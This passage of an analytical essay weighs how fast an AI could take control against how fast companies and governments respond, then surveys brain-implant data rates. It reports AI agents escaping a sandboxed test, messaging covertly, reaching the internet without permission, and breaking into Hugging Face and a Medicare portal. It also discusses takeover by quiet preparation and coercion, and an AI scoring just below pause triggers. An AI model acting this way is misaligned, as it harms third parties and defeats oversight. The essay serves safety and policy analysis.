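So replication could be very fast for a while, and an AI could do a lot with far less than a trillion kilograms of machines. The harder problem is getting the first self-copying machine to work. Bacteria show that tiny machines can copy themselves in 20 minutes, but they took billions of years to evolve, and they make more bacteria rather than whatever an engineer specifies. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's assemblers couldn't work, because mechanical fingers would be too large and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules without them. Forty years after his book, nobody has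 built a general-purpose assembler. That is only weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, since few people have tried very hard, but it is a good reason not to count the 13 hours from the day a superintelligence appears.

### Gaining control before the world looks different

*Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in one calendar year once AI could do all the scientists' intellectual work. Believers in a fast takeoff expect AI to become vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes, and then to produce centuries' worth of new technology in months, weeks or even days. On the slower view, AI can't accelerate like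 that until it has also automated the physical work of making chips and everything else it runs on, which takes years. Many people who worry less about AI expect no takeoff by this measure.

The measure is useful for judging when the world would look different, but an AI could become impossible to stop before then. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage, and Planned Obsolescence suggests that a six-month lead in AI would probably give the leader that advantage if it meant a lead of centuries in weapons. The leader would need to make only a few of those weapons to be dangerous, and streets and factories might look the same as before.

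An attacker could also prepare slowly and act quickly. Moore and colleagues pointed out that a more sophisticated worm than Slammer could have stopped spreading once it had infected every vulnerable machine, then stayed hidden to do harm later. An AI might spend a year quietly gaining access to computers, money and people, then use all of it in ten minutes, so that the takeover would seem to everyone else to have lasted only that long. This is probably the most plausible version of Harris's scenario, but somebody could notice the preparation during that year.

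Keeping control would be harder than seizing it. An AI needs electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and at present people supply all of these. If it killed or lost those people before it had robots to replace them, it would soon stop working. Building enough robots, and the factories to maintain them, would take years on ordinary estimates. It would be quicker to keep people working by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Human coups sometimes succeed within a day because the plotters similarly take over an existing army and government. It is much harder to estimate how quickly an AI could take over a whole country this way, let alone several rival ones, than how quickly bacteria grow.

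The world can also change visibly without anyone gaining control of it. If companies in several countries had equally capable AIs, they might introduce many new medicines and machines in ten years without any of them being able to dominate the others.

Physical limits make it less likely that a superintelligence could remake the world in hours, which gives people more time. This supports Deutsch's argument to some extent, but the limits also slow brain implants, which have to go through animal tests, surgery and human trials. An attack over a computer network needs none of these. Amodei lists better implanted devices among the things AI might help to invent, but he estimates that AI would need 5 to 10 years to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in neuroscience.

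## Measuring how fast people and institutions can respond

A cyberattack can do its damage in minutes, so a quick response matters a lot. Response time is how long it takes to notice a harmful event, understand it, decide what to do and do it. A driver who sees a child run into the road does all of this in a second or two. Organisations are much slower, partly because the people who notice a problem are rarely the ones who can explain it or have the authority to act.

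| Stage | A person | A company | A government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to months | Hours to months |
| Understanding | Seconds to hours | Hours to weeks | Days to months |
| Deciding | Seconds to days | Hours to weeks | Minutes to years |
| Acting | Seconds to hours | Minutes to weeks | Hours to years |

These ranges are rough estimates, and the same institution can fall at either end. About an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, US aviation officials ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land. They already had the power to give that order, and air traffic controllers knew how to carry it out. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and took more than three years to come into force, in August 2024, because legislators had to agree on what it should require.

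Two incidents in 2026 give more exact figures. Both involved OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, agents got out of the sealed-off test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards.

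| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to a hacking test but decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way onto the internet |
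| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity inside its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and running the model mainly responsible |
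| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents took under 13 hours to get from their first foothold to full control of several groups of Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It did so without knowing whose agents they were, so an organisation can sometimes act before it fully understands an event.

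OpenAI had both the agents and the alerts, but took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect the two. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data. Three days later, staff investigating the alert in OpenAI's network found some Hugging Face credentials and told Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack.

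Better alarms alone would probably not have prevented this. The first sign of trouble came more than six weeks before the break-in. By 27 June the staff on call had noticed the activity and roughly worked out where it came from, but they then made the wrong decision. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand how significant the agents' messages were.

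### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

The other incident happened earlier but took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files behind a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Many of the times below come from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out as a timeline.

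| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber security centre |
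| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 22 September | OpenAI briefs officials on what the agent did |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes the breach public |

The Australian prime minister's figure of 84 days is the difference between the date of the breach in American time and the date of the email in Australian time. The actual elapsed time was just under 83 days. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but the released documents and later reports put it in June.

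OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice what its agent had done, and discovered it only when it reviewed billions of old test and training runs. It then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

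The government lost time too. OpenAI had emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The message sat there for almost 36 hours. Reading it faster, with or without a brain implant, would have saved perhaps a minute. Officials then needed four days to confirm the flaw and another week to be confident they knew what the agent had been doing.

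OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, and the government said the information was not particularly sensitive. But Kwon agreed that without OpenAI's email Australia might never have discovered the breach. Institutions don't respond to events they never notice, so averages taken from known incidents make them look faster than they are.

### What delays cost when progress speeds up

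AI keeps improving while an institution works on its response. The table shows how much AI progress would happen during each of four delays, measured by how long that progress would take at today's pace.

| Delay | At 10 times today's pace | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 hours (the agents' route to control at Hugging Face) | 5 days | 8 weeks | 1.5 years |
| 9 days (OpenAI tracing the attack) | 90 days | 2.5 years | 25 years |
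| 84 days (telling Australia) | 2.3 years | 23 years | 230 years |
| 3 years and 3 months (the EU's AI Act) | 33 years | 330 years | 3,300 years |

The largest numbers are impossible if software improvement has a limit. Davidson and Houlden think 6 to 16 years of progress are left at today's pace. At a thousand times that pace, software would reach the limit in two to six days, before a company that responded as slowly as OpenAI did in July had traced the attack.

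To find the pace at which a response becomes too slow, we have to decide how much progress it can safely miss:

highest safe pace = progress the response can miss / response time

Suppose a response is out of date once AI has made a year's worth of progress at today's pace. A company that needs 29 days to review an incident can keep up until progress is about 13 times as fast as now. That is a little above the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues think could follow within a year and a half of full automation. If the company needs 84 days, it falls behind at about 4 times today's pace. A law that takes three years and three months is already too slow, and would be even at half today's pace. If a response is instead out of date after six months' worth of progress, all these limits fall by half.

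The AI Act needed updating before it was finished. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year and a half after the European Commission proposed the law, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while still negotiating the rest. But some laws go out of date more slowly than others. A duty to report a break-in within two days would still apply to next year's models, while a list of forbidden techniques might need constant revision.

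The calculation also treats response time as fixed, although AI can shorten it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. If every part of a response sped up as much as AI did, people would fall no further behind. But meetings, votes and court hearings are unlikely to speed up that much, and an agency that checks its inbox once a day gains little from finishing its analysis in an hour.

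### Responses that do not wait for a person

Some responses are fast because people decided on them long before the event. US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. After a 20% fall, they close for the day. These rules, known as circuit breakers, halted trading four times in March 2020. Computers trigger the halt, and people then have 15 minutes to find out what has happened and decide what to do. Even the five-second pause in the flash crash of 2010 was long enough for prices to steady.

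Automated defence works similarly on computer networks. A program can cut off a suspicious machine within seconds and leave the investigation to people. Hugging Face's first warning came from AI that sorted through security data, and the company later changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI began monitoring models live during training, with alarms for unauthorised internet use. It then told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. That is much faster than 84 days, but at a thousand times today's pace, more than five years of progress would still happen in 48 hours.

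Companies and governments can also agree in advance on what will trigger a response. For example, a company might promise to pause training if a model passes a test of its ability to make biological weapons. The company can then act on the result without first debating whether to pause. It helps if someone outside the company can check the result, because the company has a strong reason to conclude that its model fell just short of the threshold.

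False alarms limit all these methods. Suppose a company's automated monitor checks a million agent runs a day, ten of which are dangerous. If it catches all ten but also flags one harmless run in a thousand, it will raise about 1,010 alarms a day, 99% of them false. The company could tolerate that if each alarm paused one run for ten minutes, but if each one stopped all the company's research, staff would soon turn the monitor off.

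While responding to an attack on the company, Hugging Face staff asked commercial AI models to analyse it. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out, so Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers. Rules meant to slow attackers can therefore also slow defenders who haven't arranged access beforehand.

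Automatic responses are most useful when a mistake is easy to undo. A mistaken trading halt delays trades by 15 minutes. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false. An automatic counter-attack would have been faster than Petrov and might have started a nuclear war. On 27 June 2026, people overruled a useful alert. A rule that stopped any test after such an alert would have halted the test two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might also have stopped many harmless tests, since the models were supposed to be hacking.

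People also cannot set a trigger for an event that nobody has imagined. In early July, OpenAI blocked the routes its agents had used to communicate and reach the internet, but the agents had found other routes by the day after the tests resumed. Broader rules, such as one against any unexpected internet connection, leave fewer gaps but cause more false alarms.

People may also change their behaviour because of the trigger. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell because they feared the market was about to close. An AI that knew which result would trigger a pause could likewise try to score just below it.

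### Why defence may keep pace in software but lag in biology

Chan and colleagues expect the balance between attack and defence to vary by field. In software, an AI that finds a flaw can often help write the fix too, and a company can send that fix to millions of computers within hours. Attackers and defenders both work at the speed of AI, so neither has to fall behind.

That is possible but not guaranteed. The Slammer worm could spread because many owners hadn't installed Microsoft's fix. Defenders also have to protect every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Software defence will probably keep pace best at companies that install fixes automatically and can use AI as good as the attackers'. Small firms and government agencies with old systems may fall behind even if the best defences are excellent.

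In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, deliver it and give it to each person. If infections double every three days, they can multiply a millionfold in 60 days. That is about the length of the shortened vaccine trial that Amodei thought might be enough, and even designing the vaccine instantly would not make the trial any shorter.

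People can avoid some of this delay by doing slow work before an outbreak. They can stockpile masks, improve ventilation and test sewage for new viruses without knowing which virus will come. Chan and colleagues recommend funding better medical countermeasures and warn that AI that can help with biological weapons might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

### Preparing before an explosion starts

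Progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures now and activate them when the evidence warrants it. This resembles a circuit breaker, except that people would still decide when to activate many of the measures.

Some of their proposals would help governments notice an explosion. Companies would report how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly their software is becoming more efficient and what incidents their internal systems have caused. Governments could also have independent evaluators test systems before companies use them internally, or place auditors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Internal use matters because companies use their most capable systems themselves first, and current reporting rules either cover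 this use poorly or don't specify what to measure. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, for example, was never intended for public release.

Other proposals would help governments decide and act faster. Governments could set limits in advance on how fast AI capabilities may increase, or require working safety measures before a company expands its automated research. They could also arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research workloads, which would be much less disruptive than switching off a whole centre. Chan and colleagues suggest emergency plans for loss of control, mass unemployment and international crises, and war games to rehearse them. They also want officials to use AI safely in their own work so that government can move faster.

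A government needs legal authority, trained inspectors and reliable measurements before it can pause a workload within an hour, and the safeguards could take years to establish. Chan and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing research at every company except a favoured one. Checks on those powers therefore also need to exist before an emergency.

### Proposals to slow development

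Governments and companies could slow AI down instead of speeding up their response. If progress is half as fast, half as much of it happens during a 29-day review. Amodei argued for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

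One objection is that delay would also lead to deaths. If AI would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, getting it a year later means 100,000 more people die. Chan and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion could bring medical benefits forward by years or decades, and say policymakers should weigh this against the risks.

Competition is a more practical difficulty. If the leading company stops for a year and a rival six months behind carries on, the rival will finish the year six months ahead, and it may be less careful. The same applies to countries. An agreement to slow down therefore needs a way to verify that everyone is complying, and Chan and colleagues recommend developing the tools before governments need them.

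A general slowdown would also delay AI that defends computers or helps with safety research. It may also be unnecessary, since AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, or run into the physical delays that slow experiments and factories. These are good reasons not to impose a long slowdown today based on a forecast. They are much weaker objections to preparing the means to impose one, because governments could choose not to use those means, but might not have time to create them during an intelligence explosion.

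Slowing AI progress would most help reviews and laws keep up. It would do little about an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where existing models gained control in 13 hours and the defenders took two days to remove them. Outside evaluators could help in both cases, because they might notice a problem that a company has overlooked or would prefer to explain away. People who reject a slowdown could still support the outside evaluation in Amodei's proposal.

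Governments had taken only early steps by December 2026. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry in October that it would welcome compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and by then it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Australia had set up a taskforce and a rapid review of the Medicare breach, and its government was expected to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. If that law takes effect in June 2027, a year will have passed since the breach. If AI advanced ten times faster than it does now, it would make as much progress in that year as it would in ten years at today's pace.

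## Measuring what brain implants can do now

Deutsch expected people to keep up with AI by adding technology to their brains, but neither he nor Harris described a device that would do this. The newest implants are mostly experimental medical devices for people who can't move or speak. They generally read signals from the brain without sending any back, so their potential use to anyone else depends first on how much information they can read.

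### How an implant turns brain activity into action

A neuron fires by producing a brief electrical pulse, which an electrode can pick up only from very close by. Engineers usually place electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, because it often keeps producing commands after injury or illness has stopped them from reaching the muscles.

*High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of such a system in BrainGate, a long-running university research programme. The researchers used arrays of 96 electrodes in the brain area that controls the hand. A program called a decoder estimated from the pulses which way the user wanted to move a cursor. To train it, a paralysed man tried to move along with a cursor that moved by itself, which let the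 researchers link firing patterns to directions. He then steered the cursor himself by imagining movements of his whole arm, and clicked by imagining squeezing his hand. The researchers retrained the decoder on his attempts at steering.

Speech implants work similarly. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes an implant that Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, gave to Kenneth Shock. Shock has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. The implant records from brain areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. Software turns the signals into speech sounds and then words, and a computer speaks them in a copy of Shock's voice. He trained it on set sentences, first saying them aloud, then mouthing them, and finally without moving.

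Both decoders match one person's brain activity to movements the person is attempting or imagining. Neither requires a general account of how the brain represents ideas, the "neural code" that Harris thought people might have to crack first. This makes a modest implant easier to build than he suggested. It also means the device picks up what the user is trying to do or say, but doesn't give a computer access to everything the user knows.

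### Why writing is harder than reading

An implant can write to the brain by passing small currents through its electrodes, which makes nearby neurons fire. In the visual cortex, this can make a person see spots of light. Neighbouring points in a person's view correspond to neighbouring patches of that cortex, so engineers know roughly where to send the current for each spot. The brain has a similar map of the skin for touch.

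Artificial sight is at an early stage. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists a human vision trial as upcoming and describes an implant in a blind cat called Kaya. Musk expects the first images to be about as detailed as early Atari graphics, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

Nobody has a map like this for knowledge of French or chess. Such knowledge depends largely on the strengths of huge numbers of connections between neurons, which are arranged differently in each person. An electrical current makes neurons fire briefly, but it can't set all those connections to chosen strengths.

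Skills depend on the body too. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) considers copying a pianist's brain activity into another person. The pattern would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and way of correcting mistakes. People learn to ride a bicycle by wobbling and recovering, and a recording of someone else's brain can't replace that practice. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up learning, and leaves open whether a device could ever write purely factual knowledge into the brain.

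### Measuring speed in bits per second

Researchers usually test cursor control on a grid of squares. The computer highlights one square at random, the user tries to select it, and the test continues for a fixed time. The user's score, the achieved bitrate, is

achieved bitrate = log2(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / time in seconds

where N is the number of squares. Pandarinath and colleagues consider it a better guide to practical communication than a related measure, the information transfer rate, because it allows for the need to correct errors. The logarithm measures how many yes-or-no choices it takes to single out one square. Each wrong selection cancels a correct one, because somebody typing would have to delete the mistake, and the formula uses N − 1 because one square would have to serve as the delete key.

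Suppose a user makes 60 correct selections in 60 seconds on a grid of 900 squares, with no mistakes. The base-2 logarithm of 899 is about 9.8, so the rate is about 9.8 bits per second. Six additional wrong selections in the same minute would lower the rate to about 8.8.

The number of squares in the grid affects the score. With more squares, each correct selection conveys more bits, but the squares are smaller and harder to hit. One correct selection per second on a grid of 36 squares gives 5.1 bits per second. When the BrainGate team moved one participant from 36 squares to 81, his rate rose from 3.7 to 4.2 bits per second. Scores from different grids are therefore only roughly comparable.

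Researchers usually report speech and typing results in words per minute. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* puts the information in English text at 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter. This is less than the 4.7 bits each letter would carry if all 26 were equally likely, because readers can guess much of what comes next. At 1.3 bits per character and five characters per word, 100 words per minute is about 11 bits per second.

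### Results in people

BrainGate participants have mostly controlled cursors at 1 to 4 bits per second. *Home Use of a Percutaneous Wireless Intracortical Brain-Computer Interface* found that two people did about as well with a wireless version as with cables. In *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, a man steered a cursor using electrodes in an area that controls speech, so one implant might work for both speech and cursor control.

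Neuralink reports higher speeds. Its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, reached 4.6 bits per second in his first session and 8.0 later (Neuralink, 2024). In October 2026 the company announced a record of 11.32 bits per second, which would take about 69 correct selections a minute on a 900-square grid. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) cautions that the figure comes from Neuralink's own technical publication and that laboratories use different tests. The record is also one participant's best score.

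Neuralink's device remains experimental. The company had 21 participants in January 2026, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients as Elon Musk Continues Push* (2026). By November it had more than 30, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

The best evidence about speech comes from Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old man with ALS whose own speech is very hard to understand. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that he used a BrainGate implant with 256 electrodes at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced close to two million words at an average of 56 words per minute. More than 99% of the words were correct, according to Paradromics' *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability*, which cites the published study. At his average speed, two million words take about 600 hours, so he wasn't producing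 words for most of the time the system was running. Because he used the implant in ordinary life, this result is more informative than a record set in a short test.

Neuralink has reached 75 words per minute with a speech prototype, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Управління iPhone силою думки* notes that the company hasn't given exact accuracy figures. Without them, the prototype is hard to compare with Harrell's implant, because a decoder can go faster if it is allowed to make more mistakes.

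| Implant | People | Task | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, 2017 | 3 | Cursor | 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second | 93% and 98% of clicks correct for two of them |
| BrainGate wireless, at home | 2 | Cursor | 1.5 to 1.8 bits per second | 95% and 98% of selections correct |
| Electrodes in a speech area | 1 | Cursor | 2.9 bits per second | 93% of selections correct |
| Neuralink record, 2026 | 1 | Cursor | 11.3 bits per second | Score already subtracts errors |
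| BrainGate speech, at home | 1 | Attempted speech | 56 words per minute | Over 99% of words correct |
| Neuralink speech prototype | 1 | Speech | 75 words per minute | No figures released |

Other companies try to do less damage to the brain. Synchron threads its electrodes into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. But the electrodes sit farther from the neurons, and the device seems to be much slower as a result. A competitor's comparison implies that it carries only 1 or 2 bits per second.

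Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the brain's surface. US regulators cleared the film in 2025 to stay in place for up to 30 days, which is too short to show how long a permanent version would last. Surface electrodes can work reasonably well. In *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding*, one participant reached 4.15 bits per second with them during a 12-day experiment.

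Paradromics' *Give ‘Em Something to Talk About* mentions that China has approved an implant for commercial use, and Chip.pl reports that a Chinese brain chip has entered the country's health insurance system. That puts China ahead in making implants part of ordinary medicine, but commercial approval doesn't show that an implant has a high information rate. A device that helps a paralysed person open and close a hand can be very useful at a bit or two per second.

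### Two hundred bits per second in sheep

The highest information transfer rate in the field comes from Paradromics, an American company. The company's *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second in sheep, and says this is 10 to 20 times what BrainGate and Neuralink had shown in people. Paradromics (2026) gives averages of 201.9 and 230.1 bits per second for two animals, about nine months after surgery.

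The researchers played sequences of tones to the sheep, recorded from the part of the brain that processes sound, and had a decoder identify the tones. They then calculated how much information the decoder's answers gave about the tones. This measure differs from the achieved bitrate in cursor tests, so the comparison with BrainGate and Neuralink is only approximate. The researchers also demonstrated the method with text by giving each letter its own sequence of five tones.

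The test measures how well the implant records and how quickly the system decodes. At the top speed, the system took 56 milliseconds to produce an answer, which is fast enough for conversation. This is good evidence that electrodes can carry 200 bits per second when the brain contains a signal that rich and the decoder knows what to look for. But the researchers chose the tones and the sheep only had to hear them, so the test is no evidence that a person could use an implant to express 200 bits of their own choices every second.

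Paradromics now has human results, but they don't include a comparable number. Its first long-term participant, a woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease, received the implant in June 2026. In September, the company announced that she had answered open questions in her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone. The announcement quotes two replies that the system decoded without a mistake, but gives no speed or overall error rate.

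### How implants compare with hands and voices

Able-bodied people typically use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Neuralink figures reported by Tesla North. Pandarinath and colleagues give typical speeds for typing and speech. The table converts words into bits at 1.3 bits per character and uses a typical silent reading speed of 240 words per minute.

| Activity | Usual measure | Approximate bits per second |
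|---|---|---|
| Typing on a phone | 12 to 19 words per minute | 1 to 2 |
| Touch typing | 40 to 60 words per minute | 4 to 7 |
| Harrell's speech implant | 56 words per minute | 6 |
| Neuralink's speech prototype | 75 words per minute | 8, before subtracting errors |
| Using a mouse | Grid test | 8 to 10 |
| Neuralink's cursor record | Grid test | 11 |
| Speaking | 90 to 170 words per minute | 10 to 18 |
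| Reading | 240 words per minute | 26 |

Implants have therefore reached the speeds of ordinary computer use, which is remarkable for someone who can't move. A healthy person would gain very little from them, because Harrell's implant is about as fast as a competent typist and speaking aloud is faster than either speech implant.

Part of the speed also comes from software. Speech decoders often use a language model to choose likely words, much as a phone suggests the next one. In the 2017 BrainGate tests, researchers left out word prediction to measure the implant itself, and participants typed at only about 3 to 8 words per minute.

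### The estimate of 10 bits per second

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue that people couldn't make much use of a faster connection. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they surveyed tasks including typing, movement, perception and memory, and estimated that all run at around 10 bits per second. The senses take in far more, and *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a figure of 280 million bits per second for vision.

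Jiang explains that the estimate counts only differences that affect the outcome of a task. In typing, pressing a key harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same. The rate for typing is the number of characters per second multiplied by the information in each character. A very fast typist produces 120 words, or 600 characters, per minute, which is 10 bits per second at one bit per character.

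The method works for memory too. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion possible arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. Someone who memorised a scrambled cube in six seconds would take in about 11 bits per second. Memorising the cube doesn't involve moving the fingers, so slow fingers can't explain this rate.

One objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. To turn one face of a cube, the solver has to position several fingers, keep a grip and correct for small slips, and the estimate counts all of that as a single choice. Jiang accepts this way of counting but doesn't think it settles how fast people could go. Zheng and Meister's data come from people using ordinary bodies and tools, so the brain might form plans faster than anyone can carry them out. Nobody has measured this faster planning, and it may not exist.

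Paradromics argues in *Give 'Em Something to Talk About* that designing implants around the limit risks losing much of what makes life worth living. The company has a commercial interest in high data rates, but the point is reasonable. Tone of voice and small facial movements matter to people even when they don't change the words.

The company also puts transcribed speech at about 40 bits per second, four times Zheng and Meister's figure of 10. Much of that gap probably comes from how the bits are counted. At 150 words per minute, speech reaches 40 bits per second only if each character carries 3.2 bits, and a listener who can guess the next word from the conversation receives far less new information than that. The figure of 10 is best treated as a rough estimate. Conversation might well carry 15 bits per second, but a rate in the thousands would be very hard to reconcile with these measurements.

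### Whether the device or the brain sets the limit

The device is still a large part of what limits speech implants. People with healthy voices talk about two or three times as fast as Harrell does with his implant, so better electrodes and decoders should bring real gains. Cursor implants have little of that gap left to close. Neuralink's record is already above its own figure for ordinary mouse users, and the best score at the company is 17.1 bits per second on a grid of 1,225 squares, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. That score takes about 100 correct selections a minute, which leaves 0.6 seconds to see each new square, find it and react to it. An implant can shorten the reaction, and Neuralink has tried a cursor that jumps straight to its target, but the user still has to notice the square.

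More electrodes don't necessarily mean more information either. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that, according to Musk, only 10 to 15% of the electrodes in Arbaugh's implant were working. Arbaugh still scored far above the earlier BrainGate participants.

Musk promised in October 2026 that output through the implant would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Matching normal speech in that time looks plausible. Going far beyond it would require people to decide what to say much faster than they talk, and Jiang gives reasons for doubt. A speech decoder has to separate words the user means to say from words the user is reading, imagining or deliberately holding back. The more of this activity an implant can detect, the more time the user has to spend approving or rejecting words. Software that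 skipped this step would send more words, including some the user hadn't chosen to say.

Jiang also points out that mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that brains have to keep time with muscles, which work at similar speeds across mammals. If so, the pace of human thought may be built into the brain as a whole, and replacing the hand with an implant wouldn't increase it. This evidence is only suggestive, because no mammal has evolved a brain without muscles to control.

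The evidence suggests that the brain limits communication to at most a few times the speed of speech. It is strongest for deliberate choices and words, and weaker for things like images, which people might be able to convey in some untried way. Tests of these implants measure how fast people can express their thoughts. Deutsch's argument depends on faster thinking, and none of the implants has made a person think even twice as fast, let alone a thousand times. Whether a faster connection would still make people safer is a separate question.

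### Surgery, fading signals and replacement

A surgeon places Neuralink's implant in the skull, and a robot inserts its flexible threads into the brain. Any such operation can cause bleeding or infection. By January 2026, Neuralink said it had recorded no serious adverse events caused by the device, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*. This is encouraging, but the count is the company's own, and with only 21 participants the true rate could still be as high as 13% at the usual 95% confidence level. A person who has lost the ability to speak might reasonably accept that uncertainty, but someone who can use a mouse has much less reason to, because the implant is no faster.

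Signals can weaken after a successful operation. Some of Arbaugh's threads pulled back from the brain tissue. Neuralink changed its procedure, and Tesla Mag reports better signals in 18 of the next 20 participants. Paradromics explains that over longer periods, the insulation on electrodes can break down, material can build up on their surfaces, and scar tissue can form around them.

The signals also drift from day to day even when the electrodes work, so a decoder trained on Monday may be less accurate by Friday. Neuralink's participants used to spend an average of 55 minutes a week recalibrating. The company has trained software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings to find patterns that stay stable, which cut recalibration to about 10 minutes a week for some users. In one experiment, a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration. The News International's *Neuralink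 brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that a model trained on one participant outperformed another participant's existing decoder after the company adjusted only 1% of the model. If that works widely, new users might need much less training.

Software can compensate for drift, but it can't recover a lost signal. Harrell's implant worked for nearly two years, and one earlier BrainGate participant had 5.2 years' experience with an implant. Paradromics claims four years of stable recordings in animals. None of this yet shows that a high-speed implant can last for decades, so a healthy 30-year-old who wanted one for life would probably need brain surgery more than once.

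## Deciding what an implant would have to do to be a safeguard

Casey Harrell's brain implant lets him speak and work full time, according to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026). But it restores speech, which most people already have, while Deutsch expected implants to help people keep up with AI. "Keeping up" can mean at least four things, and an implant could help with one and be useless for the others.

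| Function | What the implant would have to do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information faster | Carry more useful information between a person and a computer than eyes, voice and hands can | Compare what people understand and convey per minute with and without it |
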